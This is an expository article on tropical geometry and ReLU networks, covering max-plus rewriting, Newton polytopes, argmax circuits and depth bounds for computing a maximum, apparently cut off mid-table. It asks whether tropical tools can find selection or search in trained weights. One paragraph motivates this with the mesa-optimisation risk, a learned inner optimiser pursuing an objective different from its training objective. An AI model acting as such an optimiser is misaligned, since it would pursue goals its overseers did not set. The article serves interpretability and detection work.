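# Tropical geometry as a tool for finding selection and argmax structure in ReLU network weights

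## ReLU networks, max-plus algebra and what counts as selection

Tropical geometry is a branch of mathematics that replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with addition. Under these rules, a polynomial becomes a piecewise linear function, meaning one whose graph is made of flat pieces, and questions about equations become questions about polyhedra. Neural networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) also compute piecewise linear functions, so since 2018 researchers have used tropical geometry to bound the number of pieces a network's function can have, shrink networks and describe their decision boundaries.

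A less settled use is interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what procedure it carries out. Many procedures of interest include a step that scores several options and proceeds with the best, as when a chess program picks a move. Max-plus algebra is less suited to finding that step than you might expect of an algebra whose basic operation is the maximum. The reasons follow directly from the definitions.

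### ReLU networks and their pieces

The ReLU is the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates it with affine maps, that is, maps of the form Ax + b, where the matrix A holds weights and the vector b holds biases. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write a network with d hidden layers as

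f = T(d+1) ∘ σ ∘ T(d) ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T(1)

Here each T(i) is an affine map and σ applies the ReLU to every coordinate. One of their examples has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(y), h3 = ReLU(−y)

k1 = ReLU(−h1 + h2 − h3), k2 = ReLU(h2), k3 = ReLU(h3)

f(x, y) = k1 − k2 + k3

For the input (1, 2), both hidden layers are (1, 2, 0) and the output is −1. Since h2 − h3 always equals y, the network simplifies to max(−y, min(0, −x)).

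This function is piecewise linear, meaning continuous and affine on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that every ReLU network computes such a function. Conversely, for any piecewise linear function, some ReLU network computes it. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the output is one affine function. The example has three linear regions. The output is 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where 0 < x < y, and −y everywhere else.

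The activation pattern of an input lists which units are on (positive output) and which are off. At (1, 2) the pattern is 110110, reading the first layer and then the second. The example has seven patterns but only three linear regions. Five of the patterns fill areas of the plane, and two occur only on rays where y = 0. Inside the region where the output is −y, units can switch on and off as the input moves without changing the output formula. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which differ mainly in whether they depend on the particular network, as two do, or only on the function it computes, as the other four do.

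### Arithmetic with maxima

*Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Naitzat and Lim, 2018) uses a ⊕ b for max(a, b) and a ⊙ b for a + b, so 2 ⊕ 5 = 5 and 2 ⊙ 5 = 7. The distributive law still holds. For example, 3 + max(2, 5) and max(3 + 2, 3 + 5) both equal 8. However, tropical addition (⊕) has no inverse. If max(a, b) = 5 and b = 5, we can't recover a, because it could be any number up to 5.

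Multiplying x by itself tropically gives x + x = 2x, so powers become slopes and a monomial becomes an affine function. A tropical polynomial is then a maximum of finitely many affine functions, which makes it convex. In *Tropical Geometry and Machine Learning*, Maragos, Charisopoulos and Theodosis (2021) show that the ordinary quadratic ax² + bx + c becomes max(a + 2x, b + x, c). With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 this is max(2x, x + 1, 0), which equals 0 up to x = −1, then x + 1 up to x = 1, then 2x. Zhang and colleagues restrict the slopes to non-negative integers, as in classical algebra, while Maragos and colleagues allow any real slope, which suits trained weights better.

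The standard small example in two variables is max(x, y, 0). *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Chu and Kuo, 2025) describes its creases as three rays from the origin, pointing left, down and diagonally up to the right. Along each ray, two of the three terms tie for the maximum. Algebraists call this set of ties the tropical hypersurface. If the three terms are read as scores, it is the boundary where the highest-scoring term changes.

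A tropical rational function is a difference of two tropical polynomials. The two-layer example above is one because it equals max(x − y, −y, 0) − max(x, 0). Zhang and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly the tropical rational functions.

Each tropical polynomial has an associated polyhedron, its Newton polytope, which is the convex hull of its slope vectors. For max(x, y, 0) the slopes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which span a triangle. For max(2x, x + 1, 0) they are 2, 1 and 0, and the polytope is the segment from 0 to 2. Removing the middle term would leave this segment unchanged, even though that term attains the maximum between −1 and 1. Adding the offset as an extra coordinate makes the term's role visible. The points become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the middle one lies above the line through the other two. If the middle term were x − 1 instead,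 its point (1, −1) would lie below that line, and x − 1 is never the largest of the three. In general, a term that never attains the maximum corresponds to a point below the upper surface of the convex hull of these extended points.

Taking the maximum of two tropical polynomials gives a polynomial whose polytope is the convex hull of the union of their polytopes. Adding them gives one whose polytope is the Minkowski sum of the two, the set of all sums of one point from each. In one variable, the polytope of max(x, 0) + max(2x, 0) is the segment from 0 to 3, the sum of the segments from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2. In two variables, the polytope of max(x, 0) is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), that of max(y, 0) is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and their Minkowski sum is the unit square. A Minkowski sum of line segments is called a zonotope. One hidden ReLU layer with non-negative output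 weights yields a zonotope because each unit contributes one segment.

The square comes from comparing x and y separately with zero, while the triangle comes from taking the maximum of x, y and 0 together. The triangle is not a zonotope, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. The geometry can therefore partly distinguish a joint maximum from a set of separate thresholds, at least for convex functions this small.

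The same correspondence also runs from polytopes to functions. The support function of a polytope gives, for each direction x, the largest inner product of x with a point of the polytope. For the segment from −1 to 1 it is |x|, for the triangle above it is max(x, y, 0), and for the simplex whose corners are the unit vectors it is max(x1, …, xn). As *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) sets out, support functions match polytopes one to one with the convex piecewise linear functions that scale with their input, and the corners of the polytope are exactly the gradients the function can have. For example, the gradient of max(x1, x2, x3) is (1, 0, 0) where x1 is largest, (0, 1, 0) where x2 is, and (0, 0, 1) where x3 is, so it identifies the largest input.

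### The maximum and the argmax

The argmax is the index of the largest score, not its value. The index and the value behave very differently inside a network.

A ReLU network can compute a maximum exactly. For two numbers, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), an identity that *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) lists among the exact ReLU operations, along with absolute values, minima and clipping. For more numbers, a network can take the maximum of each pair and then repeat the process on the results. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives an exact network for the maximum of d numbers, using the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) to carry values from one level to the next.

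The argmax jumps. Write it as a vector with a 1 in the winning position and 0 elsewhere. For the scores (2, 1.999) it is (1, 0), for (2, 2.001) it is (0, 1), and there is no continuous way from one to the other. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so none of them computes the argmax exactly for all real inputs. It can do so if the inputs stay away from near-ties, and finite precision guarantees that. If every score is a multiple of 2^−p, two different scores differ by at least 2^−p. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use this to build an argmax out of ReLUs, a construction they credit to Saunshi and colleagues' *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). For each candidate d the network computes

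g_d = 2^p · ReLU(2^−p − Σ_{j≠d} ReLU(x_j − x_d))

The inner sum adds up the amounts by which other scores exceed x_d. If nothing exceeds it the sum is zero and g_d = 1. If anything does, the sum is at least 2^−p and g_d = 0. Take p = 2, so that scores are multiples of 0.25, and the three scores 1.25, 2.00 and 1.75:

| Candidate | Score | Total excess of the others | 0.25 minus that total | g_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
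| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate 3 scores one step below the winner, which is just enough to make its output zero. When the scores are not on the grid, the construction can give a losing candidate a nonzero output. For the scores 2.00, 1.90 and 0, the output is (1, 0.6, 0), and as the second score approaches 2, its output approaches 1. At an exact tie, both top candidates get a 1. The lemma therefore assumes a unique maximum, and the remark in its proof that g_d equals 1 only for a strict winner is true only under that assumption.

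The weights in this construction include the factor 2^p, which doubles with each bit of precision and reaches 65,536 for sixteen binary places. Comparing n candidates takes n(n − 1) inner units. There is no obvious reason for training to produce weights this large, so a learned argmax will probably be softer than this one.

The usual soft version of argmax is the softmax, which turns scores z1, …, zT into the positive weights e^{z_t} / Σ e^{z_j}. It also needs a gap between the top score and the others to approximate argmax closely. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) recalls a bound: if the top score leads all others by at least γ, the softmax differs from the exact argmax by less than 2Te^−γ, summed over coordinates. With three scores and a lead of 5, the bound is about 0.04. With a lead of 1, it is about 2.2, which is uninformative because two such weight vectors never differ by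 more than 2. The maximum also has a soft version, θ·log(e^{a/θ} + e^{b/θ}), which tends to max(a, b) as θ shrinks to zero. For a = 3 and b = 1, it gives about 3.13 at θ = 1 and agrees with 3 to nine decimal places at θ = 0.1.

### Selection and search inside a network

Selection, as an internal computation, means scoring several candidates and letting the best-scoring one determine what happens next. Computing a maximum is not enough. For example, a network that evaluates a chess position might output only the highest value among the available moves, without passing on anything else about the best move. To play that move, the network would also need the move's index and would have to pass on the information associated with it.

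ReLUs can do the passing on as well. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* has a gate for it:

Gate(t, b) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − Rb) − ReLU(−t) + ReLU(−t − Rb)

For any t between −R and R, this equals t when b = 1 and 0 when b = 0. Suppose the three candidates from the table have contents 7, −3 and 4, and R is 10. Gating each content with its g_d and adding the results gives 0 − 3 + 0 = −3, the content of candidate 2. A few layers of ordinary ReLUs therefore form a complete selection circuit.

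Besides evaluating candidates and selecting among them, search also generates or represents them, and it usually repeats the cycle. The blog post *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* gives a similar but shorter description: going over some vectors to select the one most useful for producing an answer.

Safety researchers want to detect search because training may produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one it was trained on. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this risk in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents it, with search by planning as the example, and adds that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. Some engineers build optimisation into networks on purpose. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues (2026) tested layers that solve an optimisation problem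 during each forward pass, in language models of up to a billion parameters. They reported better language modelling than earlier recurrent networks, but the layers needed more computation. Some networks trained on games and mazes also plan. Optimisation is harder to find in a network that nobody designed to perform it.

### Why finding a maximum detects nothing

Every ReLU unit computes max(t, 0), so every ReLU network contains a maximum, including networks that do nothing resembling a choice. For example, the carrying trick from the exact maximum network, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), contains two maxima but just returns z.

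Rewriting a ReLU network in max-plus form does not by itself show that the network performs selection. For example, max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) expands to max(0, x, y, x + y), a maximum over four terms, but the network computes only two independent thresholds, and no unit computes a score for x + y. Each term corresponds to one combination of active and inactive units. Requiring maxima over more terms does not solve the problem, since by a theorem of Wang and Sun every piecewise linear function of n inputs is a signed combination of maxima over at most n + 1 affine functions.

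A unit that compares two quantities with each other, rather than with zero, performs selection only if those quantities are scores of alternatives. The signs of a single unit's weights don't show whether they are. The unit in a + ReLU(b − a) does compare two scores, with weight +1 on b and −1 on a. But any unit with weights of both signs can be read as comparing two quantities. For example, ReLU(3x − 2y + 1) can be read as comparing 3x + 1 with 2y.

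Behaviour under intervention can be a better guide to whether a circuit performs selection. In the circuit above, the scores are 1.25, 2.00 and 1.75, the contents are 7, −3 and 4, and the output is −3. Raising the first score to 1.75 leaves the output at −3, but raising it to 2.25 changes the output to 7. While candidate 1 does not have the highest score, changing its content from 7 to 9 has no effect. The sum max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) fails this kind of test because raising a positive y raises the output whatever the value of x. A useful detector has to find comparisons among scores in which the highest-scoring candidate controls the later computation and the other candidates have no effect unless their scores overtake it.

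*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so there is no agreed standard to borrow here. The working definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is a reasonable substitute. It calls for an explanation in terms of internal variables and causal pathways that is localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. The localisation requirement may be its main weakness. The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against picturing a distinct "optimization module" separate from the rest of the network. If that is right, the parts of a search may be spread over many units that also do other work.

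### Three questions for a detection tool

Any proposed tool, tropical or not, should be judged by whether it shows that the function selects, whether it shows where in the weights the selection happens, and how much computation it needs as the network grows.

Inputs and outputs alone can provide evidence about whether a function performs selection. A Newton polytope that is a triangle rather than a square is evidence of this kind, and it applies to every network that computes the same function. It therefore can't show how a particular network's weights implement the selection. For example, the maximum of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), b + ReLU(a − b), and ½(a + b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)). These are three different sets of weights with the same function and polytope. To locate the selection, a tool has to identify particular units or weights, and changing them has to change the output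 as the selection hypothesis predicts.

Small examples are most misleading about the size of the max-plus expansion. A sum of n ReLUs that each read a different input expands into 2^n terms, one for each set of active units. Ten units give 1,024 terms, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. A single layer of a modern language model has thousands of units.

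## A three-candidate network rewritten in max-plus form

A short recurrence turns any ReLU network into a difference of two tropical polynomials. For a network that compares three candidates, the result contains a maximum over three terms, but also terms unrelated to the comparison, which soon outnumber the related ones.

### The equivalence theorem

The equivalence that Zhang and colleagues proved between networks and tropical rational functions covers feedforward networks with integer weights, real biases and activations of the form max(t, c). The threshold c is 0 for a ReLU and −∞ for a unit that passes its input on unchanged, such as a linear output. The recurrence takes a network to its two polynomials. To go the other way, they build a network from the polynomials by merging terms two at a time with the identity

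max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q)

This takes at most ⌈log₂ r⌉ + 2 layers, where r is the number of terms in the longer polynomial.

Much of this was already known, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, had proved that ReLU networks with real weights represent exactly the piecewise linear functions. Their construction needs at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers for n inputs, so two are enough for any such function of three inputs. Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018), in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*, worked in parallel with Zhang and colleagues. They treated single layers as tropical polynomials with real slopes, mainly to bound the number of linear regions, and noted that they had already represented ReLU units by Newton polytopes in a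 2017 paper. The recurrence from Zhang and colleagues is the useful addition for interpretability, because it starts from the actual weights of a deep network.

### From one layer to the next

Suppose every unit in some layer has the form F − G, where F and G are tropical polynomials. The next layer multiplies these outputs by a weight matrix A and adds a bias b. Negative weights cause a difficulty because multiplying a maximum by a negative number turns it into a minimum. For example, −2·max(x, y) = min(−2x, −2y), which is not convex and so not a tropical polynomial.

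Zhang and colleagues therefore write A = A₊ − A₋, where A₊ keeps the positive weights and A₋ holds the sizes of the negative ones. The row (1, −3) becomes (1, 0) − (0, 3). The new polynomials are

H′ = A₊F + A₋G + b

G′ = A₊G + A₋F

F′ = max(H′, G′)

The next layer's ReLUs receive H′ − G′ = A(F − G) + b and output max(H′ − G′, 0) = max(H′, G′) − G′ = F′ − G′. F′ and G′ involve only positive multiples, sums and maxima, so both are again tropical polynomials. At the input, F = x and G = 0.

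The original theorem needs integer weights because Zhang and colleagues allow only whole-number slopes. They argue that this loses little, because you can approximate the weights by fractions and multiply by a common denominator, so that 0.37 and −1.52 become 37 and −152. They add that scaling all weights and biases by the same constant makes no difference. Strictly, that holds only if the layers after the first have no biases. If you multiply the weights of two successive layers by 100, the weighted sums in the second layer grow by a factor of 10,000, so its biases must grow by the same factor.

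Finding selection does not require integer weights, because the same recurrence works for real weights if the slopes can be real numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove this version too, but set it aside because expressions with real slopes, called tropical signomials, fall outside tropical algebraic geometry. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, call the integer condition "merely an artifact" of the distinction between these and expressions with integer slopes. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, extend the real version to any activation that is a difference of two tropical signomials. Newton polytopes and Minkowski sums work the same way with real slopes.

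### Working through the example

The example network takes three scores and computes how far the better of the first two exceeds the third, or 0 if it doesn't. Its first layer has five units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(−x2), h4 = ReLU(x3), h5 = ReLU(−x3)

The second layer has one:

k = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 + h5) = ReLU(max(x1, x2) − x3)

The sum h1 + h2 − h3 is the merging identity with p = x1 and q = x2. In the first layer, only h1 compares two scores. The other four units carry x2 and x3 forward, with two units for each score because a single ReLU would cut off negative values. For the scores (2, 5, 1), the first-layer values are (0, 5, 0, 1, 0) and the output is 4.

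The first step of the recurrence gives each unit its own F and G:

| Unit | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | max(x1, x2) | x2 |
| h2 | max(0, x2) | 0 |
| h3 | max(0, x2) | x2 |
| h4 | max(0, x3) | 0 |
| h5 | max(0, x3) | x3 |

The second-layer unit has weight +1 on h1, h2 and h5, and −1 on h3 and h4. Its G therefore adds the G entries of h1, h2 and h5 to the F entries of h3 and h4, and its H does the reverse:

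G = x2 + x3 + max(0, x2) + max(0, x3)

H = max(x1, x2) + max(0, x2) + max(0, x3) + x2

Both contain the expression C = x2 + max(0, x2) + max(0, x3). So G = C + x3 and H = C + max(x1, x2), and the larger of the two is

F = C + max(x1, x2, x3)

For the scores (2, 5, 1), C is 11, F is 16 and G is 12, and the difference is 4 as before. Since C cancels in F − G, the network's function is max(x1, x2, x3) − x3. The recurrence does not perform this cancellation, and we spot it easily here only because we know what to look for.

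The Newton polytope of max(x1, x2, x3) is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). F's polytope is the Minkowski sum of this triangle and the two segments from the origin to (0, 1, 0) and to (0, 0, 1), shifted by (0, 1, 0) because of the separate x2 in C. The triangle is a summand, as hoped, but the two segments come only from units that carry values through. The sum is a solid with ten corners and eight faces: a hexagon, a square, four parallelograms and two copies of the original triangle.

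C also depends on conventions. If slopes can be negative, the first layer needs no splitting, because ReLU(x1 − x2) is already a tropical polynomial with G = 0. The recurrence then gives C = max(0, x2) + max(0, x3) − x2 − x3, which translates the polytope but does not remove either segment. More generally, you can add any tropical polynomial to both F and G without changing the function. Brandenburg and colleagues illustrate this with two decompositions of a single ReLU. It is therefore risky to compare the polytopes of two networks before removing the common summands, for which there are separate methods.

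### How the number of terms grows

H expands to a maximum over eight sums and G to a maximum over four, so F has twelve terms. The term 2x2 + x3 occurs in both H and G, so eleven are distinct.

One of the eleven terms, 2x2 + x3, is redundant. Lezeau and colleagues test a term by collecting the inequalities under which it is at least as large as every other term. The term is needed only if the solutions fill a region of full dimension. Comparing 2x2 + x3 with 3x2 + x3 and x2 + x3 forces x2 to be 0, and comparing it with 2x2 + 2x3 and 2x2 forces x3 to be 0. The remaining solutions are the points (x1, 0, 0) with x1 ≤ 0, which form only a ray in three-dimensional space. Deleting the term leaves ten, one for each corner of the polytope.

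Lezeau and colleagues provide a software library, TropicalNN.jl, that converts trained networks to tropical form, and they show that pruning can often shorten the resulting expressions. However, pruning can't remove the terms that the carrying units add to F, because most of these do attain the maximum somewhere. Suppose we extend the example by one layer, so that it compares the best of the first three scores with a fourth. The network now has to carry x3 through two layers and x4 as well, and the recurrence gives

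F = C′ + max(x1, x2, x3, x4), with C′ = x2 + x3 + max(0, x2) + 2·max(0, x3) + max(0, x4)

This has 39 different terms, of which 23 matter. If the network keeps adding scores one layer at a time, each term that matters corresponds to a possible combination of a winner and the signs of x2 to xn. Their number is 2^(n−1) + (n − 1)(2^(n−2) + 1):

| Scores compared | Terms in the maximum itself | Terms that matter in F |
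|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,825 |
| 20 | 20 | 5,505,043 |

The network for twenty scores has only 397 ReLUs. Nearly all of the 5.5 million terms record the signs of scores that the network was just passing from one layer to the next.

Densely connected networks can have far more terms, at least before pruning. A sum of two maxima expands into every combination of their terms, so the counts multiply across all the units that feed into the next layer. Brandenburg and colleagues bound the number of terms. With hidden layers of five units followed by a single output ReLU, the bound for G is 2^5 for one hidden layer, 2^55 for two and 2^555 (about 10^167) for three. F can have twice as many terms as G.

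Most of those terms are redundant. The network with three hidden layers has 16 ReLUs, so it has at most 2^16 = 65,536 activation patterns. Across inputs that share a pattern, the same side attains each maximum in the recurrence, so F and G are both affine there. Neither polynomial therefore needs more than 65,536 terms. This bound is much tighter, but it still doubles with every extra ReLU.

### Decision boundaries

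Zhang and colleagues also used the translation to describe a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs where its output equals the threshold between two classes. If a network with a linear output computes f − g and the threshold is c, the boundary is contained in the tropical hypersurface of max(f, g + c). Each boundary point lies on the hypersurface because f equals g + c there, so a term of f ties with a term of g + c for the maximum.

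To apply this to the example, we need to drop the final ReLU. With it, the output is 0 at every point where x3 is the largest score. These points fill a solid region, which no hypersurface can contain. Without it, the output is max(x1, x2) − x3, and with a threshold of 0 the network classifies inputs by whether either of the first two scores beats the third. Leaving out C, we have f = max(x1, x2) and g = x3, and the hypersurface of max(x1, x2, x3) consists of three walls:

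- x1 = x3, with x2 no larger
- x2 = x3, with x1 no larger
- x1 = x2, with x3 no larger

The decision boundary consists of the first two walls. On the wall where x1 = x2, two terms of f tie with each other, and the output stays positive except at the edge where all three scores are equal. This is why the theorem states only containment, not equality. The extra wall is useful for finding selection because the best candidate changes from 1 to 2 there. The classifier's answer is the same on both sides, so the decision boundary doesn't show that change.

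If we keep C, the hypersurface also includes the planes x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, which cut the original walls into smaller pieces. The hypersurface then has 16 flat pieces. Five belong to the decision boundary, three mark the change between candidates 1 and 2, and eight exist only because the network represents each of x2 and x3 with a pair of ReLUs.

The containment also requires that no term of f coincide with a term of g + c, a condition Zhang and colleagues state only in their supplement. The example violates this condition when C is included, because 2x2 + x3 is a term of both. The containment still holds here because F has a crease wherever max(x1, x2, x3) does.

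Brandenburg and colleagues identify which walls of the hypersurface form the boundary by marking each corner of the polytope as positive if its term comes from f and negative if it comes from g. Each wall corresponds to an edge of the polytope, and the boundary consists of the walls whose edges join a positive corner to a negative one. In the triangle, the corners for x1 and x2 are positive and the corner for x3 is negative, so two of the three edges correspond to boundary walls. The third edge joins the two positive corners and corresponds to the change between candidates 1 and 2. If C has already been removed, this labelling separates changes of class from changes of candidate within a class.

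*On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) shows how to obtain the polytope directly from the weights of a classifier with two outputs. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer and, in its simplest form, no biases. The boundary, where the two outputs are equal, lies in a hypersurface whose polytope is the convex hull of two zonotopes. For example, a hidden unit with input weights a and output weights 2 for the first class and −1 for the second contributes a segment of 3a to the first zonotope and does not affect the shape of the second. Each segment can therefore be traced to a unit without expanding anything. However, the formula does not cover the three-candidate network, because x3 enters the comparison only at the second ReLU layer.

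### Whether the translation detects selection

In the example, removing C leaves max(x1, x2, x3) − x3, which shows that the network compares three quantities jointly but does not establish that it selects one of them. The triangle also appears when a network only applies one threshold after another. For instance, ReLU(ReLU(u) − v) equals max(u, 0, v) − v, although u and v need not be scores. Even in the example, the network outputs only the margin between the highest score and x3, without any content belonging to the winning candidate.

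*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* makes a related criticism of tropical work on language models.

This 2026 paper notes that counting regions "does not by itself yield interpretability" and instead associates each region with a concept. The three-candidate network would need similar labels for x1, x2 and x3.

The final F and G also don't show where in the weights the comparison happens. Each term of F depends on which ReLUs are on or off across the whole network. Rebuilding a network from the ten terms of F and the four of G by Zhang and colleagues' method can take up to six layers, while the original network had two.

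The intermediate polynomials are more useful. In the example, h1 supplies the edge of the triangle between x1 and x2, the second-layer unit adds the third corner, and the carrying units supply the extra segments. Interventions are consistent with this reading. Setting h1 to 0 changes the output to ReLU(x2 − x3), which removes candidate 1 from the comparison. Setting h3 to 0 has no effect when x2 is positive. When x2 is negative, it raises the first two scores by the same amount, and the higher one still determines the result. But this network has separate units for comparing and carrying by design. In a trained network, a single unit may do some of both, which would make its contribution to the polytope much harder to interpret.

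The size of the description depends on whether you expand the polynomials. If you don't, each unit needs only one F and one G, written in terms of those in the previous layer, and the whole description is a few times the size of the network. But this is the same network in different notation. To find a triangle in it, you need the expanded terms or the polytope, and the chain of 397 ReLUs already has millions of terms.

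## Computing the maximum of n numbers: from tournaments to two hidden layers

The three-candidate network compared its scores in two steps, and its intermediate polynomials showed what each unit did. If every network that computes a maximum had to work in a similarly recognisable way, a detector could search the weights for that structure. Since 2021, mathematicians have studied a precise version of this question by asking how many hidden layers a ReLU network needs to compute max(x1, …, xn) exactly. A proof in October 2026 showed that two hidden layers are enough for any n, although earlier evidence had suggested that repeated rounds of pairwise comparison were unavoidable.

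### The tournament

A tournament network finds the maximum in the way a knockout competition finds a champion. Each match takes three ReLUs, two to carry a forward and one to compare it with b:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b − a)

A tournament of four numbers has two matches in the first hidden layer and a final in the second. Each match uses three ReLUs, so the layers have widths 6 and 3. For the scores 3, 7, 5 and 2, the first match gives 3 − 0 + 4 = 7, the second gives 5 − 0 + 0 = 5, and the final gives 7 − 0 + 0 = 7. A tournament of n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, so 1,024 numbers take ten layers and 3,069 ReLUs.

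This circuit is easy to interpret because only three of its nine units compare candidates, and their on/off states identify the winner. In the example, ReLU(x2 − x1) is on, so candidate 2 beats candidate 1. ReLU(x4 − x3) is off, so candidate 3 advances. The unit that compares candidates 2 and 3 is also off, so candidate 2 wins. Ablating ReLU(x2 − x1) by setting it to zero removes candidate 2, and the network then returns the maximum of the other three.

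### The Wang–Sun theorem and the depth conjecture

Results about the maximum apply to all piecewise linear functions because of the Wang–Sun theorem, which dates from 2005. In symbols, every piecewise linear function f of n inputs has the form

f(x) = σ1·max(A1(x)) + … + σs·max(As(x))

where each σi is +1 or −1 and each Ai(x) is a list of n + 1 affine functions of x. The earlier two-layer example has two inputs and equals max(x − y, −y, 0) − max(x, 0), so neither maximum has more than three terms.

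Zimmermann (2026) points out in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* that a network for the maximum of n + 1 numbers therefore gives a network of the same depth for every piecewise linear function of n inputs. The new network runs one copy of the maximum network for each term of the sum, feeds it that term's affine functions, and adds or subtracts the outputs.

Arora and colleagues had combined this theorem with the tournament to get their bound of ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) that this bound can't be improved. In its simplest form, the conjecture is that k hidden layers can't compute the maximum of 2^k + 1 numbers.

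Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu had proved the case k = 1 in 2017. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit bends the function along an entire line (or hyperplane), changing the slope by the same amount everywhere on it. The creases of max(x, y, 0) are three rays that stop at the origin, and no sum of these units can produce them. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, repaired a gap in the original proof, which had overlooked units that bend along the same line and cancel each other.

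The first open case was therefore five numbers with two hidden layers. Hertrich and colleagues proved that two hidden layers cannot compute this maximum if every unit's output bends only where the order of the five numbers changes. The assumption looked natural because the maximum itself bends only there, so other units would have to cancel any extra bends. It also made the problem finite. With one of the five numbers fixed at 0, there are 120 possible orderings, and the functions that are linear on each of them form a 30-dimensional space. The first hidden layer can reach 14 of those dimensions. A mixed-integer program then confirmed that the second layer always stays in a 29-dimensional subspace that does not contain the maximum.

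### Lower bounds that depend on the weights

*Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (Haase, Hertrich and Loho, 2023) proves the conjecture for networks with integer weights. The Newton polytopes of these networks have corners with integer coordinates. The proof uses their normalised volume, which is ordinary volume multiplied by the factorial of the dimension and is always a whole number for such polytopes. For example, the unit square has volume 2, and the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has volume 1. The key step is to show that with k hidden layers, every face of dimension 2^k or more has even volume. One hidden layer can produce the square, which corresponds to max(x, 0) + max(y, 0), but not the triangle, which corresponds to max(x, y, 0). In general, the maximum of 2^k + 1 numbers corresponds to a simplex of dimension 2^k and volume 1, so k hidden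 layers with integer weights can't compute it.

Trained weights are rarely integers, and Haase and colleagues concede that restricting weights to integers is implausible in practice. They also point out that the proof does not extend to fractional weights. Doubling can make an odd volume even, so an integer network might still compute twice the maximum, and halving its output weights would then give the maximum itself.

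Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth*, extended the argument to networks whose weights are certain kinds of fractions. If all the weights are decimal fractions, clearing the denominators gives a network with integer weights that computes the maximum multiplied by a power of 10. The argument about even numbers then fails because 10 is even, but a similar argument about multiples of 3 still works because 3 does not divide any power of 10. A network with decimal weights therefore needs at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. More generally, if the denominators are powers of N and p is a prime that does not divide N, the bound is ⌈log_p n⌉.

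The bound for decimal weights also covers any network with ordinary floating-point weights, if we ignore rounding during the computation. Computers store these weights as binary fractions, and every binary fraction is also a decimal fraction (for example, 3/8 = 0.375). With decimal weights, computing the maximum of ten numbers requires three hidden layers.

### Five numbers in two hidden layers

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture with an explicit formula for five numbers:

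2·max(x1, …, x5) = P1 + P2 + P3 + P4 + Q − R13 − R14 − R23 − R24

A network can compute each of the nine terms with two hidden layers, so it can also compute their sum with two. The table gives the value of each term for the scores 7, 4, 5, 2 and 3.

| Term | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | max(2x5, x1 + x2, max(x1, x3) + max(x1, x4)) | 14 |
| P2 | max(2x5, x1 + x2, max(x2, x3) + max(x2, x4)) | 11 |
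| P3 | max(2x5, x3 + x4, max(x3, x1) + max(x3, x2)) | 12 |
| P4 | max(2x5, x3 + x4, max(x4, x1) + max(x4, x2)) | 11 |
| Q | max(2x5, x1 + x2, x3 + x4) | 11 |
| R13 | max(2x5, x1 + x2, x3 + x4, x1 + x3) | 12 |
| R14 | max(2x5, x1 + x2, x3 + x4, x1 + x4) | 11 |
| R23 | max(2x5, x1 + x2, x3 + x4, x2 + x3) | 11 |
| R24 | max(2x5, x1 + x2, x3 + x4, x2 + x4) | 11 |

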